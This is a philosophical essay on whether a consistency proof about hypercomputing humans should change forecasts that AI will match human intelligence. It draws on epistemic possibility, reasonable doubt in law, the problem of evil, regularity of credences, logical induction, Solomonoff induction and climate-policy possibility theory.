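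People who argue that AI is impossible also need to say which kind of impossibility they mean. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that general AI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model the human brain. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only a practical impossibility, given current mathematical techniques, and that better techniques might remove it. In *Will AI Succeed?*, his half of a planned debate book with Bringsjord, Rapaport argues that there is "no logical reason" to think that AI will not eventually match human intelligence, because no proof that thought is noncomputable is generally accepted in the way that the halting problem proof is. Someone could agree with this and still have practical reasons for doubt.

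When people say that something "might" be true, they usually mean that it is *epistemically possible*, or not ruled out by what they know. Logical possibility is different, and neither guarantees the other. Napoleon's victory is logically possible, but nobody who knows the history can say that he might have won. Conversely, the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of pi might be a 7, since nobody has worked it out, but if it is in fact a 3, the claim that it is a 7 contradicts the axioms of mathematics.

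Ignorance alone does not make something epistemically possible. In *Possibility* (1967), the philosopher Ian Hacking imagined the mate of a salvage ship who misreads an old log and announces that a wreck might be in a certain bay. Nobody on board knows otherwise, but a more careful reading of the log would have shown that the wreck was miles to the south. Hacking thought the mate's statement was therefore false. On his account, something is epistemically possible only if nobody knows it to be false and no practicable investigation would show it to be false.

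Keith DeRose refined this in *Epistemic Possibilities* (1991). On his view, it is true to say that something is possible if no member of the relevant community knows that it is false and they have no relevant way of finding out that it is false. Context determines who belongs to the community and which ways of finding out are relevant. Suppose a doctor has run a test that can rule out cancer, and the patient's wife has not yet heard the result. She can properly say that she does not know whether it is possible that her husband has cancer, because the test may already have ruled it out.

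By this standard, a person who says that humans might hypercompute is making a claim about the state of the evidence. The relevant community surely includes the neuroscientists and physicists who study brains, and the relevant ways of finding out include their experiments. Since Chalmers himself does not regard the workings of the brain as entirely settled, the claim may well be true. But checking it requires looking at the science, and the consistency proof uses none of it. Even if the claim is true, it is weak, because epistemic possibilities can differ widely in likelihood. It is epistemically possible that it will rain in Paris on a given day and that a particular lottery ticket will win, but nobody treats these as equally likely.

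David Lewis's *Elusive Knowledge* (1996) gives the best-known account of which possibilities a person may ignore. Lewis proposes that a person knows something if their evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that we are properly ignoring. Most of the paper consists of rules for when ignoring a possibility is proper. One rule is that we may not ignore a possibility that we believe, or ought to believe, to a sufficiently high degree, and the required degree is lower when a mistake would be disastrous.

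In Lewis's example, jurors in a murder trial may properly ignore the possibility that a marvellously well-trained dog fired the fatal shot, even though convicting an innocent person would be a disaster. They would have to consider it if the victim's mortal enemy were the world's greatest dog trainer. The story about the dog is equally consistent in both cases, but the trainer gives the jurors some evidence for it.

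Another of Lewis's rules is more useful to Bringsjord. We cannot properly ignore a possibility that we are attending to, so merely mentioning the dog may be enough to stop the jurors from knowing that the defendant is guilty. Similarly, describing hypercomputing people to an audience may temporarily destroy any knowledge of P1 the audience had. But Lewis accepted that mentioning an evil demon who deceives us about everything has the same effect, and this removes knowledge of sunrises and coffee cups along with knowledge of P1. It also does not change credences, since people who can no longer claim to know that the Sun will rise do not start betting against it.

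### Reasonable doubt in law

Judges faced this problem long before Lewis, because they have to tell jurors which doubts count. The most influential answer in American law comes from the trial of John Webster, a Boston chemistry professor accused of murdering Dr George Parkman. Parkman disappeared on 23 November 1849, and searchers found parts of a body in a vault at the medical college and burnt remains in a furnace there. Nobody had seen a killing, so Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw, in *Commonwealth v. Webster* (1850), had to explain to the jury how circumstantial evidence could prove one.

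Shaw told the jury that reasonable doubt "is not mere possible doubt", because everything in human affairs is "open to some possible or imaginary doubt". If the law demanded absolute certainty, it would have to exclude all circumstantial evidence. But a strong probability was not enough to convict, and the circumstances had to exclude every other hypothesis "to a moral certainty".

One of Shaw's cases illustrates the difference between these standards. A person lay dead of a pistol wound, holding their own pistol, which had apparently just been fired. Suicide was the natural hypothesis until someone found that the fatal ball was too big for the pistol. Logic alone does not rule out suicide here, since one could add a second pistol and a thief who removed it. But he said that suicide in the manner suggested "must have been impossible", which was true given what everyone knows about pistols.

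Shaw's court also had to deal with a possible double. Several defence witnesses swore they had seen Parkman around Boston on the afternoon he vanished. The prosecution offered witnesses to say that a man who looked very like Parkman had been on the streets at the time. The court refused to hear them, calling the evidence "too remote and unsatisfactory", although it said there might be no objection to producing the man himself. According to PBS, the jury found Webster guilty within hours.

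In another of Shaw's cases, a man's niece suddenly disappeared, and he tried to pass off another girl as her. A court convicted him of murdering his niece, who later turned up alive. The right standard helps jurors decide which doubts should stop them from convicting. But an unlikely possibility can still be true, so jurors who apply that standard will sometimes make terrible mistakes.

Shaw's words are still in use. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (2015) required a modernised version in the state's criminal trials, and the official text, *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* (2015), states that the term does not mean proof "beyond all possible doubt". In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Victor v. Nebraska* (1994), two men sentenced to death challenged jury instructions that drew on the same source. One of them, Alfred Sandoval, objected to the statement that a reasonable doubt is "not a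 mere possible doubt". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor answered that a fanciful doubt is not a reasonable one, and she quoted Sandoval's own lawyer, who had told the jury that a planet could be made of blue cheese but that this was not what they were talking about.

To explain the older language in the instructions, O'Connor drew on a 1790 lecture by James Wilson, one of the first justices of the court. Wilson divided evidence into two kinds. Demonstrative evidence concerns "abstract and necessary truths", and two demonstrations can never conflict. Moral evidence concerns things that exist but might have been otherwise, and it can usually be found on both sides, so people have to weigh it. A nineteenth-century textbook that O'Connor also quoted called it "unreasonable and absurd" to insist on demonstration in the ordinary affairs of life, but strong rationalism requires it for any event that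 is weighty, unseen and far off.

The legal standard partly supports Bringsjord. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a jury instruction that required "grave uncertainty" for acquittal, because it demanded too much doubt. A reasonable doubt can be small, so Bringsjord does not have to show that people probably hypercompute, or even that the idea is well supported, only that there is some real reason to take it seriously.

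### Mackie, Plantinga and Rowe on the problem of evil

In a similar dispute among philosophers of religion, a consistency proof answered one argument but not another. In *Evil and Omnipotence* (1955), J. L. Mackie argued that religious belief is contradictory, not merely unsupported. Believers hold that God is all-powerful and wholly good, and that evil exists. Mackie added that a good being always eliminates evil as far as it can, and that there are no limits to what an all-powerful being can do. Together these statements are contradictory, so Mackie concluded that believers must give up at least one of their beliefs.

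Alvin Plantinga replied in *God, Freedom, and Evil* (1974) with what logicians would call a relative consistency proof. Two statements are consistent if a third is consistent with the first and, together with the first, entails the second. Plantinga's third statement is about free will. Perhaps every free creature God could have made would have done wrong at least once, whatever the circumstances, and perhaps a world with free creatures is good enough to outweigh the evil they do. In that case even an all-powerful God could not have had the moral good without some moral evil. Plantinga suggested that free spirits such as Satan might be responsible for earthquakes and disease.

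Few readers find the part about Satan likely, and Plantinga said that it did not need to be. He distinguished a *theodicy*, which tries to say what God's reason for permitting evil is, from a *defence*, which says only what it might be. A defence is enough to answer Mackie, because Mackie had claimed a contradiction. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), Mackie conceded that the problem of evil does not show that the central doctrines of theism contradict one another, although he still rejected Plantinga's argument for that conclusion.

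William Rowe had meanwhile argued against the existence of God without claiming a contradiction. His paper *The Problem of Evil and Some Varieties of Atheism* (1979) describes a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire started by lightning and lies in agony for several days before it dies. As far as anyone can tell, an all-powerful being could have prevented its suffering without losing any greater good. Rowe accepted that he could not prove this, but he thought it reasonable to believe given how much suffering of this kind there is. He concluded that it is also reasonable to believe that no all-powerful God of this kind exists.

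Plantinga's story does not weaken Rowe's argument, because Rowe had already agreed that God and evil are probably consistent. To weaken it, a theist has to give some reason to think that the suffering has a point, or that people couldn't see the point if there were one. Theists have mostly argued the second, and John Danaher has compared this approach to a way of arguing that AI is dangerous.

Good and Chalmers are in Rowe's position. Neither claimed that a world without AI would be contradictory, which is the only claim that a consistency proof could refute. Bringsjord also draws a much stronger conclusion from his proof than Plantinga drew from his. The chapter concludes that people who expect the Singularity believe on faith alone. Plantinga wanted to show that theists do not contradict themselves, and he did not conclude that atheists, who cannot prove his story false, believe on faith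 alone.

### A higher standard for momentous claims

Bringsjord could reasonably reply that some claims deserve a stricter standard than others. The events he discusses are weighty by definition, and courts demand more proof to send someone to prison than to award damages. The jury instruction in Victor's case described a reasonable doubt as one that would make a prudent person hesitate in "the graver and more important transactions of life". Few transactions, if any, are graver than preparing for machines that could replace us.

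The theory of knowledge also supports this. In *Contextualism and Knowledge Attributions* (1992), DeRose describes a couple who plan to deposit their wages on Saturday because the husband remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. Ordinarily he can say that he knows it will be open. But if a large and important cheque will bounce unless they deposit the money by Monday, and his wife points out that banks do change their hours, he may do better to admit that he doesn't know and go inside to check.

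However, the couple are worried about something that is known to happen. Banks do change their hours, and the couple can easily check whether this one has. High stakes make it sensible to check for ordinary sources of error, and P1 has many, since research may stall, money may run out, and emulating a brain may be far harder than it looks. But high stakes do not make a possibility with no evidence behind it an ordinary source of error. Lewis's jurors may ignore the dog even though a life depends on their verdict, and the U.S. Supreme Court refused to count fanciful doubts in two cases where the penalty was death.

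It also matters which mistake is worse. Criminal courts demand strong proof of guilt because most people think it worse to punish the innocent than to free the guilty. If someone wrongly believes that superintelligence is coming, they may waste money and effort on precautions. If they wrongly dismiss it, they may take no precautions against something very dangerous. A stricter standard for belief protects only against wrongly believing, and the chapter applies that standard only to people who say superintelligence is coming.

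A momentous claim is not always improbable. It is sensible to ask for strong evidence of a miracle, because miracles would be rare even if they happened, and most reports of them have other explanations. A severe pandemic in the next hundred years would be just as momentous, but most epidemiologists would think it quite likely. Whether P1 is improbable depends on the evidence about brains and machines, and the importance of the event does not settle it.

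Bringsjord could still defend the rule that, in matters this serious, nobody should outright believe that the event will happen until they have a proof. Someone could follow that rule while holding a credence of 0.6 or 0.9, and could act on that credence. Chalmers writes that if there is even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now, while thousands more can go on thinking about the internet and millions about the environment.

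## The view that every consistent hypothesis deserves some credence

A forecaster who gives P1 a credence of 0.6 has 0.4 left for all the ways it could fail. Defenders of regularity hold that some of that 0.4, however little, should go to the hypothesis that people hypercompute and their machines do not. On this view, a consistency proof bears on probability because it shows that a hypothesis deserves a credence above zero.

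### Updating and betting

Rudolf Carnap endorsed regularity in 1950, Abner Shimony and John Kemeny defended it in separate papers in 1955, and David Lewis later adopted a version of it. One argument for it is that, under the usual rule for learning from evidence, no evidence can raise a credence of zero. Under that rule, when people learn some evidence E, their new credence in a hypothesis H should equal their old credence in H and E together, divided by their old credence in E. If their old credence in H was zero, their old credence in H and E together was also zero, so their new credence in H is zero whatever E is.

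Suppose a neuroscientist gives zero credence to the hypothesis that some people can hypercompute, and then meets someone who answers thousands of hard halting questions without a mistake. Under Bayesian updating, the neuroscientist's credence stays at zero. A colleague who started at one in a trillion could end up above 0.99 if the answers were a quadrillion times as probable with hypercomputation as without it. Lewis wrote in 1980 that a person who starts by giving zero credence to the wrong propositions would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

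The other main argument concerns bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, even though the person who accepts them thinks each one is fair. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity*, a post on a philosophy blog, describes an "almost-Dutch book" against anyone who has zero credence in a possible proposition. That person should think it fair to sell, for £0, a bet that pays the buyer £1 if the proposition is true. The seller could lose £1 and cannot gain anything, so refusing to sell is never worse and may be better.

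People can be open to such bets without ever having assigned a credence of zero. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain tomorrow, and also 0.5 that it will be both rainy and hot. They will sell for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it rains, and buy for £5 a bet that pays £10 if it is rainy and hot. If the day is rainy and cold, they lose £10, because their credences left no room for that outcome. Otherwise they break even. Similarly, a person may give the claim that AI will never match people the same credence as the claim that AI will never match people and people do not hypercompute. That leaves no credence for the world in the countermodel, which the person may never have thought about.

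### Logical and metaphysical regularity

The principle depends on what "possible" means. Tang explains in *Regularity Reformulated* that Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap meant logical possibility. Under *logical regularity*, a credence of zero is rational only for propositions that logic rules out. Lewis's version, *metaphysical regularity*, allows zero for any proposition that is true in no possible world, where a possible world is a way things could really have been.

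Logical and metaphysical regularity differ on the sentence "Water is not H<sub>2</sub>O." The sentence contains no contradiction, so logical regularity requires some credence in it. But many philosophers think that nothing with a different composition could have been water. If they are right, the sentence is true in no possible world, and metaphysical regularity allows a credence of zero. Tang thinks this makes the metaphysical version too lenient, because chemists had to discover what water is made of and could have been mistaken.

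The proof about hypercomputing people establishes only logical possibility, since it works by applying the word "people" to infinite-time Turing machines. It may be that a human being must have a brain made of ordinary cells and that no such brain could hypercompute. In that case, hypercomputing people would be metaphysically impossible, even though the proof is correct. So anyone who accepts only metaphysical regularity needs a further argument before giving the model any credence.

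Lewis also meant his requirement to apply to a person's starting credences, before any experience. Later evidence can reduce a credence to zero by contradicting the hypothesis. For example, a historian who treats the French defeat at Waterloo as evidence may give zero credence to the hypothesis that Napoleon won there, although that hypothesis is consistent and started with positive credence.

### Hájek's objections

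The philosopher Alan Hájek is the best-known critic of regularity. In *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* (2012), he answers the main defences one by one. He also argues that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action, in which even a tiny probability matters if enough is at stake.

Tang gives several more objections to logical regularity, many of them Hájek's. Someone having an experience of blackness can be certain that they are having it, just as they can be certain that they exist, though neither claim is a truth of logic. An all-knowing God would be certain of countless facts that could have been otherwise, so logical regularity would imply that God is irrational.

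A further and more damaging objection is that consistency alone is not enough to justify a positive credence. "Some bachelor is married" is consistent in the narrow sense, because formal logic treats "bachelor" and "married" as unrelated symbols. Yet anyone who understands the words can tell *a priori*, without looking at the world, that the sentence is false, so it is reasonable to give it a credence of zero.

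Defenders can reply by widening "logic" to include mathematics, definitions and whatever else people can know a priori. The hypercomputing-humans model probably passes this stricter test, since people cannot learn how brains work from the meanings of words alone. But the consistency proof does not show that it passes, because someone also has to check the model against what the words mean.

Robert Stalnaker proposed a version in 1970 that uses epistemic possibility instead. It avoids most of these objections, but Tang thinks it permits too much certainty. If people know that no asteroid hit the Earth in 400 BCE, this version lets them give that claim a credence of 1, although their evidence is hardly conclusive. Under this version, a consistency proof also cannot show that a hypothesis deserves some credence, because such proofs do not establish epistemic possibility.

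### Darts, coins and infinitesimals

Another difficulty arises when there are infinitely many outcomes. Kenny Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. Its exact centre could land on the vertical line that divides the board in half, but the probability of this is smaller than every positive real number. On a square board, a strip around that line one-hundredth as wide as the board has a probability of 1/100, a strip one-millionth as wide has a probability of one in a million, and the line lies inside every such strip. Easwaran calls such propositions "minuscule". Another example is that a fair coin, tossed for ever, lands heads every time.

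Lewis and Brian Skyrms tried to save regularity with infinitesimals, numbers that are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. The mathematician Abraham Robinson had given a rigorous theory of them in the 1960s. Timothy Williamson answered in 2007 with an argument about the coin. Let *p* be the probability that every toss lands heads. The tosses after the first are also an endless series of fair tosses, so the probability that they all land heads should be *p* too. The probability that every toss lands heads is the probability that the first does, ½, times the probability that the rest do, *p*. So *p* = *p*/2, which is true only if *p* is exactly zero. A defender of infinitesimals has to deny that the two series have the same probability of landing all heads.

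*More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* gives an example that does not need an endless series of events. It starts with a line from the centre of a round dartboard to its edge, like a spoke. A second spoke lies one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, a third lies one radian beyond that, and so on for ever. No two spokes coincide, because no whole number of full turns equals a whole number of radians. Rotating the pattern by one radian moves each spoke to where the next one was, which leaves the original pattern without its first spoke. Regularity requires that spoke to have a probability above zero, so the dart is less likely to hit the rotated pattern than the original. Regular credences therefore cannot treat all rotations of a pattern alike, even if the thrower has no aim.

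Infinitesimals still have defenders. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) counts it as an advantage that they let us calculate probabilities conditional on an event of infinitesimal chance.

Easwaran prefers to keep ordinary numbers and let some possible propositions have a credence of zero. In his view, a person's opinion also includes the possibilities they have not ruled out and the credences they would have on learning various things, so a single number does not represent all of it. He uses this to answer the betting argument. If someone's credence is zero, selling the bet for £0 and refusing it have the same expected value, but they can break the tie by noticing that selling could lose them money and could not gain them any.

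He replies to the charge of stubbornness that some theories of probability, such as Karl Popper's, let people update on evidence they had given zero credence. Learning exactly where the dart landed could then raise another credence from zero. Using infinitesimal credences instead of zero has no advantage here, because evidence with an ordinary positive probability can never raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one.

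These cases show that a possible proposition can reasonably have a credence of zero. But the hypothesis about hypercomputing people is not one of a continuum of equally likely outcomes, so the cases don't show that its credence should be zero. A forecaster could give it a credence of one in a million.

But forecasters cannot give every consistent hypothesis the same positive credence. One hypothesis is that people can solve the halting problem for ordinary Turing machines and nothing harder. Another is that they can also solve it for machines with an oracle for that problem, but nothing harder. The list continues without end, each hypothesis adding a harder halting problem. If each one got a credence of one in a million, the first two million would add up to 2, but the credences of rival hypotheses can total at most 1. The credences therefore have to shrink toward zero along the list, and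 regularity does not determine how fast.

### Logical inductors

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) provides the most exact link between consistency and credence. The paper covers uncertainty about logic and mathematics. Ordinary probability theory requires people to be as sure of every theorem as they are that 1 + 1 = 2, which nobody can do. For example, a person who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi can only guess whether it is odd or even.

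No computer can fully satisfy logical regularity either. Suppose a program could calculate, to any desired accuracy, credences that were zero for every contradiction and above zero for every consistent sentence. We could then test any sentence for consistency by calculating its credence more and more accurately while also searching for a proof that it is a contradiction. Eventually, either the credence would be clearly above zero or the search would find a proof. But Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide whether each sentence of standard logic is consistent. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) reached a related result for arithmetic in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. Even after they weakened the usual requirements on probabilities, they got probabilities that can be defined in the language of arithmetic but that no program can compute.

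Garrabrant and colleagues avoid the problem by letting credences break the rules at first and improve with time. Their method treats each sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The credence in a sentence on a given day is that day's price. A slow process keeps proving theorems from a set of assumptions called Γ. A *logical inductor* is a series of daily prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Roughly, this means that no trading strategy a program can compute in a reasonable (polynomial) time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The daily prices are computable. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents the method as one answer to the problem of uncertainty about logic.

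Let P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) be the value that the price of a sentence φ approaches as the days go on. Garrabrant and colleagues prove three theorems about it that apply to consistent hypotheses:

- *Non-dogmatism.* If Γ does not prove φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) < 1. If Γ does not prove not-φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) > 0.
- *Uniform non-dogmatism.* For any sequence of sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … that a program can list and that is consistent with Γ, there is a constant ε > 0 such that P<sub>∞</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≥ ε for all n.
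- *Occam bounds.* There is a fixed positive constant C such that, for any sentence φ with prefix complexity κ(φ), if Γ does not prove not-φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) ≥ C·2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>, and if Γ does not prove φ, then P<sub>∞</sub>(φ) ≤ 1 − C·2<sup>−κ(φ)</sup>.

"Γ does not prove not-φ" means that φ is consistent with Γ. So a proof that φ is consistent with Γ also proves that a logical inductor's credence in φ will settle above zero.

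The proof of non-dogmatism uses a trader with one dollar. The trader spends 50 cents on one share of φ when the price falls below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it falls below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than the dollar. If the price fell towards zero, the trader would buy an unlimited number of shares. Because Γ never refutes φ, every share could still pay $1, so the possible profits would have no limit. No efficient trader can make unlimited possible profits against a logical inductor while risking only a dollar, so the price cannot fall to zero.

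The uniform theorem covers hypotheses that need infinitely many axioms, as standard set theory does. If φ<sub>n</sub> combines the first n axioms, the credence in the whole set stays above some positive number.

None of this applies to any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after changes to its prices on any finite number of days, such as setting every price on day 23 to zero. It might briefly assign probability 1 to the claim that Euclid's parallel postulate follows from his other axioms, though it would eventually correct the mistake. The researchers describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical.

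Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on an observation gives another logical inductor, over Γ plus that observation. The guarantee then applies only to sentences that are consistent with Γ and the observation together.

### How low the floor is

The Occam bounds set a minimum credence, or floor, that falls as sentences become more complex. The prefix complexity κ(φ) is the length in bits of the shortest prefix that makes a fixed universal Turing machine (one that can run any other machine's program) output φ. Each extra bit halves the floor. The theorem does not give a value for the constant C, so the table shows the floor for two illustrative values.

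| Bits needed for the sentence | Floor if C = 1 | Floor if C = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00098 | 0.00000098 |
| 50 | 8.9 × 10<sup>−16</sup> | 8.9 × 10<sup>−19</sup> |
| 100 | 7.9 × 10<sup>−31</sup> | 7.9 × 10<sup>−34</sup> |

With C = 1, the floor for a 50-bit sentence is about one in a quadrillion, the chance of a fair coin landing heads 50 times in a row. A premise whose denial had this floor could still have a credence with fifteen nines after the decimal point. Ordinary text uses eight bits per letter, so 50 bits encodes only about six letters. A full statement of the hypercomputing-humans model, including definitions of both kinds of machine, would probably need far more than 100 bits.

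The floor also depends on the choice of language. If the language has a single symbol for "People will create AI", the denial of P1 needs only that symbol and a "not", and its floor is much higher. P1 itself then has a similar floor, because Γ proves neither P1 nor its denial.

The actual credence may be much higher than the floor. Garrabrant and colleagues note that this can happen when a sentence belongs to a particularly simple sequence. But the theorem does not give the actual credence for any sentence.

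### Solomonoff's prior and the alien box

Some well-known methods give no credence to hypercomputation. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method for predicting the next symbol in a sequence, which combines the predictions of all computable hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a starting weight, or *prior*, that is larger if a shorter program can describe it, and hypotheses that predict well gain weight as the data arrive. In the modern version, the class also includes some hypotheses that programs can only approximate from below. A device that solves the full halting problem does not correspond to any hypothesis in the class, so it never receives any weight.

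The computer engineer Wei Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, illustrated the problem with a story. Aliens offer to sell the Earth black boxes that solve the halting problem, and supply one free sample. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find no mistakes. But the AI that protects the Earth from interstellar fraud uses Solomonoff's prior, which gives such boxes zero probability, so it concludes that the sample's correct answers must be pure luck.

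The story slightly understates what Solomonoff's method can do. Suppose the scientists ask about a million programs, and k of them eventually finish. A program with the number k built in can run all million in parallel until k have finished, then report that the rest run forever. Storing k takes only about 20 bits, so a fairly short computable hypothesis gives every answer correctly. Solomonoff's method would therefore predict the answers well without treating the box's success as luck, and without ever giving any credence to the aliens' actual claim.

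Defenders of the prior disagree about why this is acceptable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) appeals to the Church-Turing thesis to argue that computable hypotheses cover "essentially any conceivable natural environment". But the thesis is about step-by-step procedures, and the hypercomputing-humans model raises the question of whether nature is limited to them. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) admits that assuming a computable environment seems restrictive, but replies that the prior is equivalent to one over a much larger class that includes random processes. That larger class still excludes the aliens' box.

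Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a better defence in a 2009 discussion with Dai. He argued that Solomonoff's method competes with every computable way of *predicting* the universe, including the reasoning of a computable person who believes in uncomputable physics, and does not assume that the universe itself is computable. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives the theorem behind this kind of argument. Suppose a predictor's loss grows by log<sub>2</sub>(1/p) bits whenever it gave probability p to what happened, so that a 50% prediction adds one bit. If a combined predictor gives another predictor a starting weight of w, its total loss can never exceed the other's by more than log<sub>2</sub>(1/w) bits. For a weight of 2<sup>−100</sup>, the difference is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence is and whatever produced it.

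Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, looked for cases that this defence does not cover. Suppose someone with a hypercomputer works out each guess that Solomonoff's method will make and chooses the opposite symbol. The method is then wrong every time, while the simple rule "always guess 0" is right infinitely often. Yudkowsky answered that the method's probabilities would move so close to 50% that it would lose only a finite number of bits. Both can be right, because Dai counts wrong guesses and Yudkowsky measures how confident they were.

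Dai's other point matters more for the hypercomputing-humans model. If a person could think with the help of uncomputable physics, their way of predicting would not be computable, and Yudkowsky's guarantee would not apply to it. The people in the model think this way, so the defence works only if the model does not describe us.

Extending the prior to stronger machines, such as Turing machines with a halting oracle, does not fix the problem. Dai points out that the extended prior still gives zero probability to devices that solve the halting problem for *those* machines. Sterkenburg describes a related problem that the philosopher Hilary Putnam found in 1963. Given any computable predictor, one can compute a sequence that it fails to learn, by always choosing a next symbol to which it gives a probability of at most one-half. So no computable method can learn every computable pattern, and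 Solomonoff's own method is not computable. Adding oracles does not help, because the same kind of argument applies at each higher level.

In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a way to avoid the mismatch between the predictor and its hypotheses. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that use the same oracle, and may answer at random in borderline cases where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. With such an oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class of hypotheses it considers. But the class contains only what machines with that oracle can compute, so many consistent hypotheses still get no credence.

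Any prior would give some hypothesis too little credence. Dai asks us to take any probability distribution over the whole numbers and consider the smallest number to which it gives less than some extremely small probability. That description is short, so a prior that favours simplicity should give the number a higher probability, but by definition this one does not. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* leaves open whether Solomonoff's method is nevertheless good enough for practical purposes. It may well be, since a method can predict well without giving every possibility the credence it deserves.

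### What regularity requires of a forecaster

If we accept logical regularity, at least for hypotheses that nobody can rule out a priori, the hypercomputing-humans model should start with some credence, and P1 should start below 1. The proof does not determine the gap, which could be 0.4 or 10<sup>−30</sup>. P1 is consistent too, so people who are sure that AI will never match them must also give it more than zero credence, unless they can prove that it is false. A forecaster at 0.6 and a sceptic at 0.001 already meet this requirement. Only someone at exactly 0 or 1 has to change their credence, and any change, however small, is enough.

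## The view that possibilities matter for decisions even without credences

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) used an example to show that a bare possibility can sometimes settle a decision. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun when someone warns him that it might be loaded. Nobody has reason to think that it is, and nobody has estimated the odds, but he would be wise to put it down.

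If many decisions are like this one, a consistency proof could matter to people deciding what to do about AI, even if it barely changes a forecast. Regularity requires some credence in every consistent hypothesis but doesn't specify how much, and governments and companies often have to act before anyone can give them a probability they trust.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. *Possibilistic forecast verification* (2026) illustrates the difference with two 50:50 forecasts. A statistician makes one about a coin after a hundred flips, and a pundit makes the other out of ignorance, about a match between two obscure teams that have never met.

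### Possibility theory and climate models

Possibility theory gives each outcome a degree from 0, for an outcome that is ruled out, to 1, for an outcome that is fully possible. The degree of "A or B" is the larger of the two degrees, whereas the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes are added. An outcome and its opposite can therefore both have degree 1, which is how the theory represents complete ignorance.

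Some philosophers think climate scientists should use such degrees for the predictions of their most complex models. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has treated agreement between models as a rough guide to how likely a prediction is. But the models share many assumptions, so they may agree because they share a mistake. In *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, Joel Katzav gives the example of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. Around 2010, climate models could make this system collapse this century only if modellers added about ten times as much fresh water as the best estimates of the amount that caused past collapses. Nobody could say how far this flaw distorted the models' other predictions. If each model shows only that an outcome is possible, agreement among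 ten models shows no more than that.

Dethier (2023), in *Against Possibilist Interpretations of Climate Models*, accepts that this approach may be better in some cases but denies that it can replace probabilities in general. Dethier points out that a simplified model can still be reliable, and that a probability distribution gives at least some information about extreme outcomes. Katzav replies that there is no reliable way to tell what the models' successes imply about the predictions that matter. That is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities, but planners who give up probabilities still need a way to choose among the possibilities.

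### Betz on which scenarios count

The philosopher Gregor Betz compared two rules for choosing which scenarios to consider in a decision. Under *modal verificationism*, a scenario counts only after someone has shown that it is possible, while under *modal falsificationism* it counts until someone shows that it is impossible. In *What range of future scenarios should climate policy be based on?* (2009), Betz attributed the first rule to the IPCC and preferred the second. Climate scientists had not found a robust upper limit for future warming, which Betz took as a reason to cut emissions even more drastically than people were then proposing.

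As the climate scientist Judith Curry (2019) explains, the choice of rule determines whether the burden of proof falls on the person who says that a scenario is possible or on the person who denies it. Both rules have drawbacks, since verificationism leaves out dangers that nobody has yet established, while falsificationism includes every danger that nobody has refuted.

In *Varieties of Possibility*, Betz (2009) called this a dilemma and proposed to escape it by reporting several kinds of possibility instead of one. *What's the worst case?* (Betz 2010) developed the idea. A scenario is a *verified* possibility if someone has shown that it is consistent with background knowledge, and it is *falsified* if background knowledge rules it out. People have described many scenarios that nobody has verified or falsified. Curry notes that these may be the most informative for managing risk.

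Verifying a possibility in Betz's sense means giving a consistency proof, but a much harder one than the proof about hypercomputing people. That proof shows that the model is consistent with set theory. Verifying the model would also require showing that it is consistent with everything known about neurons, physics and computers. Until someone shows this, the model is just a described scenario, as is a story about an AI catastrophe if its only merit is that it contains no contradiction.

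Betz doubts that even the best climate models can verify much, because they contain simplifications that scientists know to be false, and so their results can conflict with background knowledge. Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, thinks Betz's test is too strict, since researchers can only check a prediction against part of what they know, and a test that nobody can complete would leave policymakers with no advice.

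But Katzav also thinks it is too lax to count every possibility that nobody has ruled out. Suppose a six-year-old has built a world in an offline computer game. For all the child knows, a neighbour of the same age hacks into it every night while the computer is off and improves the graphics, which return to normal whenever the family looks. Nobody should plan around this possibility, and there are endless others like it.

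Katzav's own rule is that a claim is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of how the relevant area basically works, including the circumstances and the laws or mechanisms that operate there. To establish a possibility, one must show that something like those mechanisms could bring it about from something like those circumstances.

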